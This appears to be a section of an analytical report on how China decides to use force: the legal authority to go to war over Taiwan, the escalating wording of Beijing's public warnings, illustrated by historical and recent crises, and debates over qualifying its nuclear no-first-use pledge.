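Under the National Defense Law, the National People's Congress formally decides on war and peace, its Standing Committee decides on mobilization and on declaring a state of war, and the president announces the decision. For Taiwan, the Anti-Secession Law sets a different order. According to the USC US-China Institute's English text, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission decide on non-peaceful means and carry them out, then "promptly report" to the Standing Committee, so legislators might not learn of the decision until after an attack has begun.

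If a direct threat demands an immediate response, the April 2026 draft of the mobilization law similarly allows the State Council and the commission to take the necessary mobilization measures while reporting to the Standing Committee.

In practice the Party decides. Article 21 of the National Defense Law, in China Daily's text, puts the armed forces under the Party's leadership. The Central Military Commission exists as both a Party body and a state body, but the two function as a single institution, according to *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Above the commission is the "Party center", which is the Central Committee and, between its meetings, the smaller Politburo and its Standing Committee. Xi leads the Party, chairs both versions of the commission, and is China's president. The National Defense Law gives the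 commission a "chairman responsibility system", under which Xi makes the final decision.

Legal changes since 2020 have favored the commission and the Party center over the State Council, though not as completely as some accounts suggest. JURIST's *China amended national defense law takes effect* (2021) reported that the commission had taken over responsibility for defense it had shared with the State Council. The revised law gives the commission unified leadership over defending borders, sea, air and cyberspace, but leaves economic mobilization with the State Council. According to Onlinekhabar, a Nepali news site that draws on Hoffman's analysis, the final version of the 2026 mobilization law places the whole mobilization system under the Central Committee.

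The commission has shrunk from seven members to two. On August 28, 2026, the day the legislature adopted the mobilization law, it removed Zhang Youxia, Xi's second-in-command, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, after investigations into suspected violations of discipline and law. The remaining members are Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who also helps run the military's internal discipline body. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Zhang Shengmin's promotion to the Politburo on October 29.

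These removals weaken one argument that the Anti-Secession Law restrains Beijing. I-Chung Lai, who heads Taiwan's Prospect Foundation, suggested at the 2024 conference that requiring the State Council and the commission to agree may have slowed hardliners who wanted to use force. Such a requirement is a stronger check when the people who must agree are willing to refuse. The premier, who heads the State Council, is Xi's subordinate in the Party, and the commission now has only one member besides Xi who could object. A smaller commission might also make Xi more cautious, if he doubts his commanders or lacks people he trusts to run a war, but there is no public evidence of how he weighs this.

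Outsiders don't know whether the Politburo Standing Committee would vote on a war or simply be told Xi's decision. They also don't know whether a secret list of triggers exists, or who would judge that a clash had gone from quasi-war to war. Two scholars at the National Defense University, Zhao Ziyu and Zhao Jingfang, wrote in 2013 that decisions in a quasi-war come from "the highest level". But the captain of the frigate at the reef might have only minutes to decide whether to fire, and foreign governments can't tell how much authority he already has to do so.

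### Whether such elastic triggers explain anything

Suppose Taiwan amended its constitution to drop its claim to mainland China. If the PLA attacked a month later, an analyst could call the amendment a major incident under Article 8. If China only held exercises, the same analyst could say the amendment fell short of secession. The law fits both outcomes equally well, so it would not have helped predict either. "Development interests" and "core interests" are broader, and a historian could find a threat to one of them before almost any Chinese use of force.

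The risks of fighting may predict when China will use force better than its legal criteria do. Frohman and Rausch, in *The PLA in a Complex Security Environment*, find that Chinese leaders use force and coercion more aggressively against weaker countries and remain cautious when the United States might intervene directly. If they are right, knowing whether the United States intends to intervene would help more in forecasting an attack on Taiwan than studying the wording of Article 8 of China's Anti-Secession Law.

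Those who see the triggers as a serious part of Chinese strategy reply that the vagueness is intentional. If Beijing announced that a formal declaration of independence would mean war but a new constitution would not, Taiwan's politicians could safely write a new constitution. Because they don't know which acts would mean war, they have reason to avoid any that might. Lin and Lai report that Beijing has increasingly used the Anti-Secession Law to discourage foreign governments and individuals from deepening ties with Taiwan, which fits this purpose. Vague wording also lets Beijing choose not to act without breaking its word.

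This explains well why Chinese officials would choose such language, but it does not support the claim that outsiders can use the language to predict when China will fight. The explanation is also weaker for some triggers. A threat deters people only if they believe that holding back will keep them safe, but Article 8 allows China to attack when peaceful reunification has become impossible, even if Taiwan has done nothing new.

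## How Beijing announces that a line has been crossed

China has publicly warned its opponent before most of its larger uses of force. These warnings name the act that Beijing regards as aggression, and so show how it applies a political definition of attack. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller 2013), a study for the US National Defense University, compares warnings from several crises and finds a recurring pattern in which Beijing first threatens force to make the opponent stop. If that fails, the same statements help to justify an attack, because China has already publicly described itself as the injured side.

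### Who speaks, and in what words

A warning's weight depends mainly on who issues it. Godwin and Miller sort Chinese statements into three parallel hierarchies: remarks by leaders, formal protests, and commentary in People's Daily, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee.

| Rung | Leader | Official protest | People's Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | Party general secretary, president or premier | Government statement | Editorial |
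| 2 | Politburo member or vice premier | Foreign Ministry statement | "Commentator" article |
| 3 | Minister or head of a Central Committee department | Statement by the ministry's spokesman | "Observer" article |
| 4 (lowest) | Provincial Party chief or governor | Remark at a ministry press briefing | Lesser commentary |

The wording forms a second scale. Godwin and Miller list typical phrases in roughly ascending order of threat, including these:

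1. The opponent is "playing with fire".
2. China has shown "the greatest restraint and forbearance", and nobody should mistake this for weakness.
3. China "cannot stand idly by".
4. "China's forbearance has limits".
5. The opponent "will meet the punishment it deserves".
6. "Do not complain later that we did not give you clear warning".
7. China is "forced to counterattack".
8. China will not attack unless it is attacked, but will certainly counterattack if it is.

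The last phrase, which the white papers use to promise restraint, becomes a threat during a crisis, presumably because Beijing, by repeating it then, is hinting that China has already been attacked.

Godwin and Miller give more weight to who issues a warning than to its wording, since fierce language also appears in minor articles. A governor who accuses a neighboring country of playing with fire reveals little about Beijing's plans. An editorial in People's Daily is a stronger signal. One carried the "clear warning" phrase about eight weeks before China attacked Vietnam in 1979, and a similar series of protests preceded the 1962 war with India.

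Beijing does much of its signaling through public statements because its private channels with Washington are weak. Godwin and Miller report that China twice shut down the military hotline after American arms sales to Taiwan. In *War Control* (2017), a review of PLA writings on escalation, the American defense analyst Burgess Laird finds a belief that Chinese leaders would be justified in refusing to open communications in a crisis over sovereignty. American officials in such a crisis might have to rely mostly on newspapers.

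### Korea, 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25, 1950. Two days later President Harry Truman promised the South air and naval support. He also ordered the US Seventh Fleet "to prevent any attack on Formosa [Taiwan]" and told the Nationalists on the island to stop raiding the mainland (Truman Library, 1950). Truman was trying to keep the fighting from spreading, but the fleet blocked the Chinese Communists, who were preparing to invade Taiwan and finish the civil war.

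Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, protested in a cable that the United Nations circulated to the Security Council. He wrote that Truman's statement and the fleet's move together formed "an act of open aggression" against Chinese territory, in breach of the Charter's ban on force. The fleet had not fired on anyone, but Zhou treated the announcement and the naval deployment as an attack on China, half a century before Peng and Yao described a political first shot.

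China nevertheless did not attack the fleet. It suspended its preparations against Taiwan and went to war four months later in a different place and over a different act.

In September 1950 American forces landed at Inchon, broke the North Korean army and advanced toward the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two Koreas. Premier Zhou Enlai warned publicly on September 30 that China would not tolerate the invasion of its neighbor. In the early hours of October 3 he summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, and told him that China would intervene if American troops, rather than only South Korean ones, crossed the parallel. Beijing and Washington had no diplomatic relations, so India relayed the message. American officials distrusted Panikkar and suspected a bluff.

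American troops crossed the parallel within about a week. Chinese forces began crossing the Yalu River into Korea on October 19, moving at night, and attacked before the end of the month. Godwin and Miller point out that a country can threaten publicly and still attack by surprise, because the troops it assembles to make the threat credible are then in position to strike. Beijing called its soldiers volunteers, which let it fight the United States without declaring war.

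Beijing repeated the Taiwan charge once the fighting was under way. On November 28 its envoy, Wu Xiuquan, told the Security Council that he had come to accuse the United States of "armed aggression against the territory of China, Taiwan". The quotation is from the version printed by the Committee for a Democratic Far Eastern Policy (1950), an American group sympathetic to Beijing. The Council's published records from that year also list a separate complaint about the bombing of Chinese territory, so Beijing could claim physical as well as political injury.

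Zhou's October warning was a much better signal of war than the word "aggression," which would have led a reader to expect a battle in the Taiwan Strait that summer. In October, Zhou named a future act and said what China would do in response. Even so, his warning may not have described China's real threshold. Mao had been moving troops toward the Korean border since July, and historians disagree about whether he would have stayed out of the war if the Americans had stopped at the 38th parallel.

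### Zhenbao Island, 1969

Zhenbao is a small island in the Ussuri River, which formed part of the border between China and the Soviet Union. Both countries claimed the island. After a year of rising tension and minor clashes along the border, Moscow warned in January 1969 that it would use force if the provocations continued. On March 2, according to Godwin and Miller, about 300 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on the island. The Soviets apparently started a larger battle there on March 15. The two sides together may have suffered as many as 1,000 casualties.

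Godwin and Miller offer two compatible explanations. After the Soviet Union built up troops on the border and invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, Mao may have wanted to show that Soviet power did not frighten him. He may also have wanted to prepare for better relations with the United States by openly defying Moscow. Neither motive required Mao to expect a Soviet attack on the island that day.

Peng and Yao's argument could justify the ambush as a response to an intrusion on Chinese soil. Publicly, Beijing made the simpler claim that the Soviet guards had opened fire first. Chinese officials evidently thought that foreign and domestic audiences would care who had fired first, regardless of what a theory of sovereignty might allow.

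The case also doesn't fit neatly into the pattern Godwin and Miller describe. They include the Soviet border dispute among the crises in which Beijing issued escalating warnings, but also call it a possible exception to the rule that China does not risk a major war without such warnings. China had protested Soviet behavior for months but gave no warning that its troops were about to kill a patrol. The confrontation that followed grew serious enough for Soviet bombers to practice what looked like a strike on a Chinese nuclear plant.

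### Japan, 2025 and 2026

On November 7, 2025, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese naval blockade of Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. Japanese law allows the armed forces to help defend another country in such a situation. No sitting prime minister had given so specific an example before, according to the Japan Times article *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, 2026).

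Beijing's language hardened within days. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that an armed Japanese intervention would be "an act of aggression" and that China would exercise its right of self-defense, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 13, 2025* (2025). He added that those who play with fire "will perish by it". The next day, in a statement carried by Xinhua, defense ministry spokesman Jiang Bin predicted a "crushing defeat" for Japan.

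On November 21 Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, made the charge in a letter to the secretary-general. The letter, United Nations' *Letter dated 21 November 2025 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2025), repeats Lin's sentence about aggression almost word for word. It was a more formal protest, because Fu was writing on instructions to state the government's position to every UN member, whereas Lin was answering a reporter at a press briefing, the lowest kind of official protest.

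Fu accused Japan of making "a threat of force against China" through Takaichi's remarks, and cited the Charter's ban on such threats. But he used the word "aggression" and invoked China's right of self-defense only when referring to a future armed intervention. The letter therefore does not treat a speech as a first shot, and on this point it is closer to the Charter than Peng and Yao are.

The political definition depends on Taiwan's status. In Takaichi's example, China is already using its navy to blockade the island, so China has used force first. Suppose a Japanese destroyer then escorts a grain ship toward the port of Kaohsiung without firing. Fu did not define armed intervention, so Beijing could call the escort aggression, sink the destroyer and claim self-defense. That argument again assumes that Beijing's claim to the island is valid.

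Tokyo's reply, *Japan's position on China's statement against Japan* (Permanent Mission of Japan to the United Nations, 2025), denied that Japan would claim self-defense without an armed attack. It left open whether an attack on Taiwan alone would be enough. Zhou Bo (2025), a retired PLA officer at Tsinghua University, challenged Japan on this point in the South China Morning Post, arguing that Japan's law requires an attack on a foreign country and that Taiwan isn't one.

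China's embassy in Tokyo went further than Fu on the same day. Guo's *Chinese Embassy in Japan warns UN founders can act* reported the embassy's claim that if Japan again took steps toward aggressive policies, the UN's founding members could attack it without the Security Council's permission. The claim rests on the Charter's "enemy state" clauses, which the victors of 1945 wrote to apply to their defeated opponents. A commentary by the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) had already interpreted one of these clauses as authority to "act preemptively". A step toward an aggressive policy is a far lower threshold than an armed intervention, and China's white papers reject preemption. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, replied that the clause was defunct and, according to the Inquirer, cited a 1995 General Assembly resolution.

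Most of the warnings ranked low on Godwin and Miller's ladders. The highest-ranking early critic was the foreign minister, Wang Yi, a Politburo member, who said on November 23 that Japan's leader had crossed a red line. People's Daily (2025) published a commentary under the pen name Zhong Sheng, which ranks below its editorials, and the PLA's newspaper ran a scholar's signed article. "Playing with fire" is among the mildest phrases on the list. Godwin and Miller's method would have suggested that Beijing wanted a retraction and was not about to fight.

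So far, events have fit that reading. In the most dangerous reported incident, in December 2025, Japan said Chinese fighters had aimed targeting radar at Japanese aircraft near Okinawa, but nobody fired. China has mainly applied economic pressure. Johnson and Yoshida list a renewed ban on Japanese seafood, a warning to tourists and restrictions on rare-earth minerals. Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell by 98 percent in the first nine months of 2026, to 18 metric tons.

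Neither government has given way. In Xinhua's *China says Japanese authorities fail to correct wrongdoings* (2026), published on November 6, a Foreign Ministry spokesman again called Takaichi's remarks a challenge to China's sovereignty. Two weeks later, after a summit in Shenzhen, Takaichi declined to discuss hypothetical cases, according to Global Times' *Time for Takaichi to retract her erroneous ‘survival-threatening situation’ remarks* (2026). Her position could be a political first shot by Peng and Yao's test, but Beijing has not answered it with force. Fu's threat remains untested because Japan has not intervened.

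### Confrontations in which China held back

China has sometimes held back even after a foreign military killed its citizens. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington called the bombing a mistake, but Godwin and Miller write that Beijing could not accept that explanation. China protested but did not use force. If Chinese leaders believed the bombing was deliberate, they had a stronger claim to have been attacked than they had over Taiwan in 1950.

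In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane off Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. Beijing argued that China was acting defensively because the Americans had been spying. It held the crew for 11 days. Zhou Bo gives a less famous example from 2015, when Myanmar's army fired shells that landed in a village in Yunnan and injured five people. China treated the shelling as an accident.

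The United States' greater power helps explain the first two cases. Godwin and Miller find that China has consistently tried to avoid fighting American forces since the Korean War. Myanmar is much weaker than China, so fear of defeat cannot explain the third case. Beijing had no dispute with Myanmar that a war would have settled, and it could safely accept that the shells had gone astray.

Beijing has also issued some of its most serious warnings without then using force. In July 1999 Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, described relations with the mainland as a "special state-to-state relationship". People's Daily revived its "Observer" byline, which it had not used since the 1960s. China's top leader, Jiang Zemin, and several generals declared that the PLA was ready to defend China's sovereignty, and a Communist newspaper in Hong Kong reported orders to mobilize for war. The warnings dropped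 off after September 16. By then, President Bill Clinton had reassured Jiang about American policy, and Taiwan's bid for a UN seat had failed.

Some of the phrases have lost force through repetition. Beijing used the "clear warning" phrase before the wars of 1962 and 1979, but Goldkorn (2022) notes in *Editor’s Note for Monday, August 22, 2022* that it has since used the phrase several times against the United States and Taiwan, including over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. During a standoff with India at Doklam in 2017, People's Daily republished its prewar editorial from September 1962, as The Quint reported, but the standoff ended without a war.

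### What a handful of cases can prove

Godwin and Miller describe four crises in which China warned and then fought: Korea, India, the Soviet border and Vietnam in 1979. They describe five in which it warned and, in their judgment, stopped short of force: the American war in Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, and four disputes over Taiwan between 1991 and 2004. These nine cases don't show how often a serious Chinese warning leads to war, because Godwin and Miller chose prominent crises whose outcomes they already knew. Nobody has counted the disputes in which Beijing used similar language and the dispute faded without fighting. Including them would lower the share of warnings that led to war below four in nine.

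Godwin and Miller's sorting of the cases is also open to argument. Chinese antiaircraft units fired on American planes over North Vietnam in the 1960s, so one of the five cases classed as peaceful involved real combat. They can treat it as a success for deterrence because American ground troops never invaded the North. But Washington had its own reasons for not invading, and an outside observer can't tell whether China's threat worked or was a bluff that nobody tested. Hindsight also makes the wording of warnings hard to judge. The December 1978 editorial reads like an announcement of war to someone who knows that China invaded Vietnam the following February.

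A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. Chinese troops have shot first, at Zhenbao. China does not always fight back when foreign weapons kill its people, as its response to the embassy bombing showed. In the summer of 1950, Beijing accused a country of aggression without attacking its forces.

China gave public warnings before the large wars that Godwin and Miller studied. This is limited evidence for a forecast, but China would probably give warnings again before a war it had time to plan, though improved forces might tempt its leaders to rely on surprise. Small clashes leave less opportunity for warnings. At Johnson Reef in the South China Sea in March 1988, Chinese and Vietnamese troops tried to land on the same reef on the same day. The fighting, which neither side had planned, lasted about 90 minutes and caused some 70 Vietnamese casualties.

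## The no-first-use pledge and Chinese proposals to qualify it

China's no-first-use pledge is its one promise about striking first that doesn't depend on who owns an island or what counts as a provocation. On October 16, 1964, hours after its first nuclear test, Beijing declared in the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) that it would "never at any time and under any circumstances" use nuclear weapons first. Every later generation of leaders has reaffirmed the pledge.

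Unlike the general rule of striking second, the no-first-use pledge depends on a physical event, the use of a nuclear weapon. If an enemy landed an army in Shandong, sank the Chinese navy and recognized Taiwan as a state, the pledge would still forbid China to use nuclear weapons until someone else had. Both sides would know when that had happened, even if they disagreed about whose territory it happened on.

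### What China promised, and to whom

The 1964 pledge names no beneficiaries, so it covers every country. It matters most to those with nuclear weapons, because China has made a stronger promise to the others: not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons at all against states without them or against nuclear-weapon-free zones. In the 1964 text, China committed itself only to the first promise and proposed that all nuclear powers agree to the second at a world summit, though Chinese officials often present both as commitments made that year. In *Opening the Debate on U.S.-China Nuclear Relations* (Pan, Shen and colleagues 2005), Shen Dingli, a nuclear specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the second promise as a later refinement.

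China's stronger promise, not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, does not clearly cover Taiwan, because Beijing denies that Taiwan is a state. According to Shen, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said in the mid-1990s that if China would not use nuclear weapons on a foreign non-nuclear country, the promise applied to Taiwan all the more. The Pentagon's 2010 annual report, quoted in Xia's *China's Nuclear Doctrine* (2016), still listed strikes on territory that China considers its own among the cases where the no-first-use pledge might not apply.

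Chinese officials call their nuclear promises unconditional, and the 1964 pledge is unconditional in two ways. It makes no exceptions, even if China is losing a war, is invaded or is attacked with chemical weapons. It also doesn't depend on other countries making the same promise. In the 1964 statement, China urged other nuclear powers to renounce nuclear use, but it did not wait for them to agree.

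Zhao (2021) points out in *China and the International Debate on No First Use of Nuclear Weapons* that China is the only nuclear-armed country with such a policy. The Soviet Union made a similar pledge, but Russia dropped it in 1993 because its conventional forces had become weak. India's version has significant qualifications. The United States keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances.

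China's unconditional no-first-use pledge is a unilateral declaration. No inspector can verify it, no court can enforce it, and Beijing could withdraw it at any time.

### Zhu Chenghu and the Taiwan exception

In July 2005 Major General Zhu Chenghu, a dean at the PLA's National Defense University, spoke to foreign reporters in Beijing about a possible war over Taiwan. If American missiles and guided weapons struck targets on Chinese territory, he said, "I think we will have to respond with nuclear weapons". He said China would prepare to lose every city east of Xi'an, and the Americans would have to expect to lose hundreds of theirs. Lieggi's *Going Beyond the Stir* collects these remarks from press reports. Zhu's reason was that China could not match the United States in a conventional war.

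When a reporter pressed him, Zhu added that the no-first-use policy could change and had applied only to countries without nuclear weapons. This contradicts the 1964 text, which has no such limit. Under Zhu's reading, the pledge would not cover the United States, and it would add almost nothing to the assurance China already gives countries without nuclear weapons, because those countries can't use them first.

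Beijing quickly disowned the remarks. The Foreign Ministry called them Zhu's personal views, and Foreign Minister Li Zhaoxing said the no-first-use policy had not changed and would not. Zhu told a pro-Beijing newspaper in Hong Kong that reporters had taken him out of context. That October, when Donald Rumsfeld became the first US defense secretary to visit the headquarters of China's nuclear missile force, his hosts insisted that the pledge still held.

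The official denials are believable on this point because Zhu had no part in nuclear planning. Lieggi describes him as the dean in charge of foreign students, who spoke from outside the policy-making system. China also lacked the weapons to carry out what he described. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, counted about a dozen Chinese missiles that could reach the continental United States.

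But Zhu was probably not the only officer who held this view. Eric Hagt and Chen Yali, the editors who published Blair's essay, doubted that Zhu was delivering a coded message from the government but thought some Chinese leaders and military planners would agree with him. Blair also took Zhu's reasoning seriously. If China would do anything to keep Taiwan and American forces were about to defeat it there, its leaders would have to give up either the island or the pledge.

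Blair thought breaking the pledge would be suicidal for China. Chinese missiles normally sat in their silos without warheads, so crews needed a long time to prepare a launch. American satellites would probably detect the preparations, and American forces could strike first. Blair's alternative was for China to build conventional forces good enough to fight the United States to a draw over Taiwan. He suspected, without direct evidence, that Zhu might really be arguing for the money to do so.

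### Shen Dingli and the loss of conventional forces

Shen made a more careful argument in the same collection. He wrote that China's nuclear weapons originally protected the country's independence and survival, but that by 2005 nobody was threatening its survival. Its leaders had moved on to economic development and unification with Taiwan, which they called a core interest. Shen thought it logical to conclude that China would defend a core interest by any means, including nuclear weapons.

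Shen also pointed to a change in technology. During the Cold War, an enemy would have needed nuclear weapons to destroy China's nuclear missiles. By 2005, American guided bombs and missiles might have been able to destroy them with conventional explosives. If China kept its pledge, it would have to accept the loss of its deterrent without nuclear retaliation.

The collection's cover has a blunt version of his conclusion, that if a Taiwan conflict devastated China's conventional forces, it was "inconceivable" that China would not use nuclear weapons as a deterrent. In the essay, Shen adds two conditions. Taiwan must have used the opportunity to declare legal independence, and conventional weapons must be about to destroy China's nuclear force, so that its leaders have to use their nuclear weapons or lose them. Even then, he wrote of using them "as a true means of deterrence", which could mean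 threatening to fire them as well as firing them.

The step from core interests to "any means" is the weakest part of the argument. Beijing's 2011 list of core interests also includes national security, which a nuclear exchange with the United States would destroy. Lieggi adds that Chinese leaders could not predict how far Washington would retaliate, even if they fired only at military targets. They might lose power as well as Taiwan.

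Shen didn't advocate dropping the pledge. He thought the political consequences would be "prohibitive" and that they were a real restraint. Yet he also wrote that any adversary would prepare for a change of policy in a war, because China always had that choice. He wanted Chinese and American specialists to discuss the problem openly before a crisis.

His scenario depends on the military balance of 2005. China has since built much stronger conventional forces, as Blair recommended, so a quick and total Chinese defeat in a war over Taiwan is less likely. But according to *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026), American strategists still expect that if Beijing were losing a conventional war, it would threaten nuclear escalation to make the United States back down.

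### The other exceptions

Other Chinese analysts have proposed a longer list of conditions. China Brief's *China's Evolving Nuclear Strategy*, from early 2018, describes them along with replies from Chinese supporters of the pledge.

| When China might use nuclear weapons first | Reply from supporters of the pledge |
|---|---|
| Its conventional forces cannot stop a large-scale foreign invasion | Major powers now fight limited wars, and the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan showed how badly invasions can go |
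| Large-scale foreign intervention in a Taiwan war gravely threatens the PLA's objectives | The United States has such nuclear superiority that a Chinese threat would hardly affect its decision |
| The enemy's escalation indicates that it intends to use nuclear weapons | None recorded |
| Conventional weapons hit China's nuclear bases and gravely threaten its nuclear forces | China can answer with conventional missiles against the enemy's homeland and overseas bases |
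| Conventional weapons hit a target of "life-and-death value", such as the Three Gorges Dam, and do as much damage as a nuclear attack | The same, and recent wars suggest that enemies rarely attack simply to kill civilians |

China Brief took the critics' case from a lecture by Major General Jin Yinan. The list is therefore one officer's summary of other people's views, and it does not show how many analysts support each condition or how senior they are.

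The dam exception stays closest to the purpose of the pledge. The Three Gorges Dam holds back the Yangtze upstream of some of China's most crowded regions. If an American missile with a conventional warhead broke it, the flood might kill more people than a nuclear strike on a remote missile base. An analyst who judges attacks by their consequences could argue that this was equivalent to using a nuclear weapon, and that a Chinese nuclear response would therefore be retaliation.

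The problem with this proposal is that somebody would have to measure the damage. If the missile hit only the dam's electrical equipment, blacking out several provinces but leaving the wall standing, the attack wouldn't count under the proposal because the damage would be far less than that of a nuclear attack. A commander might still fear that the next missile would bring down the wall, and ask to fire before it arrived. The 1964 pledge avoids this argument because it applies regardless of how much damage a conventional weapon does.

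The Taiwan condition departs much further from the pledge. It would allow China to use nuclear weapons because the PLA was failing to achieve its objectives, even if the enemy had done no damage comparable to a nuclear attack. The condition about an enemy's intentions would allow preemption, since China would fire based on its own assessment of what the enemy was going to do. Under both conditions, the decision would depend on the judgment of leaders under great pressure rather than on an observable event.

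Critics also argued more generally that the pledge made a small arsenal less frightening. They admired Russia for using nuclear threats to make up for conventional weakness, and saw dropping the pledge as an easy way to deter a stronger enemy. Supporters answered that Russia's decision to drop its own pledge in 1993 had stopped neither NATO's expansion nor its war over Kosovo. They also warned that a much weaker nuclear power that announced it might use nuclear weapons first would give a stronger one a reason to disarm it at the start of a crisis.

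These are good arguments, but the supporters' confidence that nobody would attack a dam has become harder to justify. In June 2023, during Russia's war in Ukraine, the Kakhovka dam broke while under Russian control, and the water flooded towns along the Dnipro River. The supporters' other reply, that China can retaliate with conventional missiles, doesn't depend on the enemy's restraint.

### Pan Zhenqiang's defense

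Pan Zhenqiang, a retired major general and Zhu's former colleague at the National Defense University, called Zhu's remarks "dead wrong". He begins his defense of the pledge by arguing that nuclear weapons are too destructive to serve any purpose except retaliation for a nuclear attack, and that China has never meant them to make up for weak conventional forces.

Pan's most telling point was that a sovereignty exception would worry China's neighbors. If Beijing would fight a nuclear war with the United States to protect its sovereignty and territory, he asked, why would it not fight one with a neighbor in a territorial dispute, particularly a neighbor with American backing? China has, or has had, such disputes with India, Vietnam, the Philippines and Japan. With the exception in place, all four would have to wonder whether a dispute over a reef or a mountain pass could become nuclear. Pan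 thought the pledge had kept China's arsenal out of its non-nuclear neighbors' calculations, and that giving up the pledge would help those in Washington who warned of a "China threat".

Pan also thought that Zhu misunderstood a war over Taiwan. He expected the extent of US intervention to depend on what had started the fighting and how Beijing conducted it. If China fought only as a last resort and for a cause other governments considered legitimate, Washington might hold back. China would lose that advantage by making a nuclear threat. Pan may have been too hopeful about foreign sympathy, but his argument gives Beijing a self-interested reason to keep its pledge even when Taiwan is at stake.

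The practical case for keeping the pledge rests partly on the number of weapons China would need without it. A country that only wants to retaliate needs enough missiles that those surviving an attack can destroy some cities. One that plans to strike first and keep control of the war that follows needs many more weapons, greater accuracy and a more elaborate command system. Lieggi judged in the years after Zhu's outburst that China could not build all this without taking money from conventional forces and social spending, and without alarming its neighbors. According to Mount (2024), in *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks*, Pan predicted in 2018 that abandoning the pledge would require a great expansion of the arsenal and set off an arms race with the United States.

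This part of the case is weaker now. China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, as Zhang (2026) notes in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate it at about 600 warheads. Beijing now faces some of the consequences that Pan and Lieggi expected only for a country that had given up the pledge. Announcing an exception would still hurt China politically, because it would immediately lose the claim it has made to non-nuclear countries for six decades, that it is the most responsible nuclear power.

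### How far the proposals got

There is no public evidence that a Chinese leader has ever accepted one of these conditions. An anonymous Chinese professor told Xia that he had urged policy planners to consider a nuclear response to a conventional attack on China's strategic systems, but that planners in both the PLA and the central government were "cool" to the idea. The Pentagon, which had good reason to look for a change, reported in 2010 that some PLA officers wanted to spell out exceptions but that national leaders had given no sign of agreeing.

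China's April 2013 defense white paper omitted the no-first-use pledge, which some American experts took as a sign that Beijing was moving away from it. The next defense white paper, in 2015, explicitly restated the pledge, so the omission is poor evidence of a new policy.

Party leaders reserve decisions on nuclear policy for themselves, so a major general's lecture may show what some officers want, but it is weaker evidence of policy than a similar lecture on naval tactics would be. Larry Wortzel, an American specialist whom Xia quotes, found that the pledge was widely accepted at all levels of the PLA, but that nuclear strategists chafed at it and younger ones left room for change.

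China's leaders could have secretly approved exceptions to the pledge, and outsiders would have no way to know. They may also not have decided. A leader who has never had to choose between losing Taiwan and breaking the pledge has little reason to settle the question in advance, and good reason not to write down the answer. In *Implications of Russia's Nuclear Signaling During the Ukraine War* (2022), Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested that what Beijing learned from Russia's implicit nuclear threats over Ukraine could lead it to apply the pledge more ambiguously, including over Taiwan, without changing the wording.

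### The official position from 2024 to 2026

In public, Beijing has answered doubts about the pledge by proposing to turn it into a treaty. It first sent a draft to the other four recognized nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain and France) in January 1994. Russia agreed that year to a joint declaration that neither country would use nuclear weapons first against the other, but the other three governments made no such declaration.

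In July 2024, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs revived the idea of a no-first-use treaty in its *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative*. The parties would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another at any time or under any circumstances. The treaty would last indefinitely and allow no reservations, so neither China nor any other party could add an exception for an attack on a dam or defeat in a war.

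The draft would let a party withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had endangered its "supreme interests". Nearly identical wording appears in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons, so the clause is ordinary and no sign of bad faith. But the NPT requires three months' notice, and China's outline doesn't mention any. A government that was losing a war could withdraw and use nuclear weapons the same day without breaking the treaty. The exit clause would make the treaty less absolute, at least in wording, than the 1964 pledge, which has no such clause. The outline also has no provision for inspections.

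In November 2025, China's State Council Information Office published a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) describes it as China's fullest statement on nuclear weapons in about 20 years. The white paper repeats the no-first-use pledge in its original wording, without conditions, and calls China's nuclear policy the most "stable, consistent and predictable" of any nuclear power. It offers little explanation of why the arsenal is growing. Liang's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (2026) discusses the pledge alongside American intelligence reports that China had put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases.

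Chinese officials raised no first use repeatedly in 2026. In *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment* (2026), delivered in Geneva on February 23, China's ambassador told the Conference on Disarmament that if the United States doubted the credibility of a no-first-use commitment, the nuclear powers could negotiate a legally binding one. In the spring, China asked the conference that reviews the NPT every five years to endorse such a treaty, first in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) and then in a statement to the conference's disarmament committee. The conference ended without agreeing on a final document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

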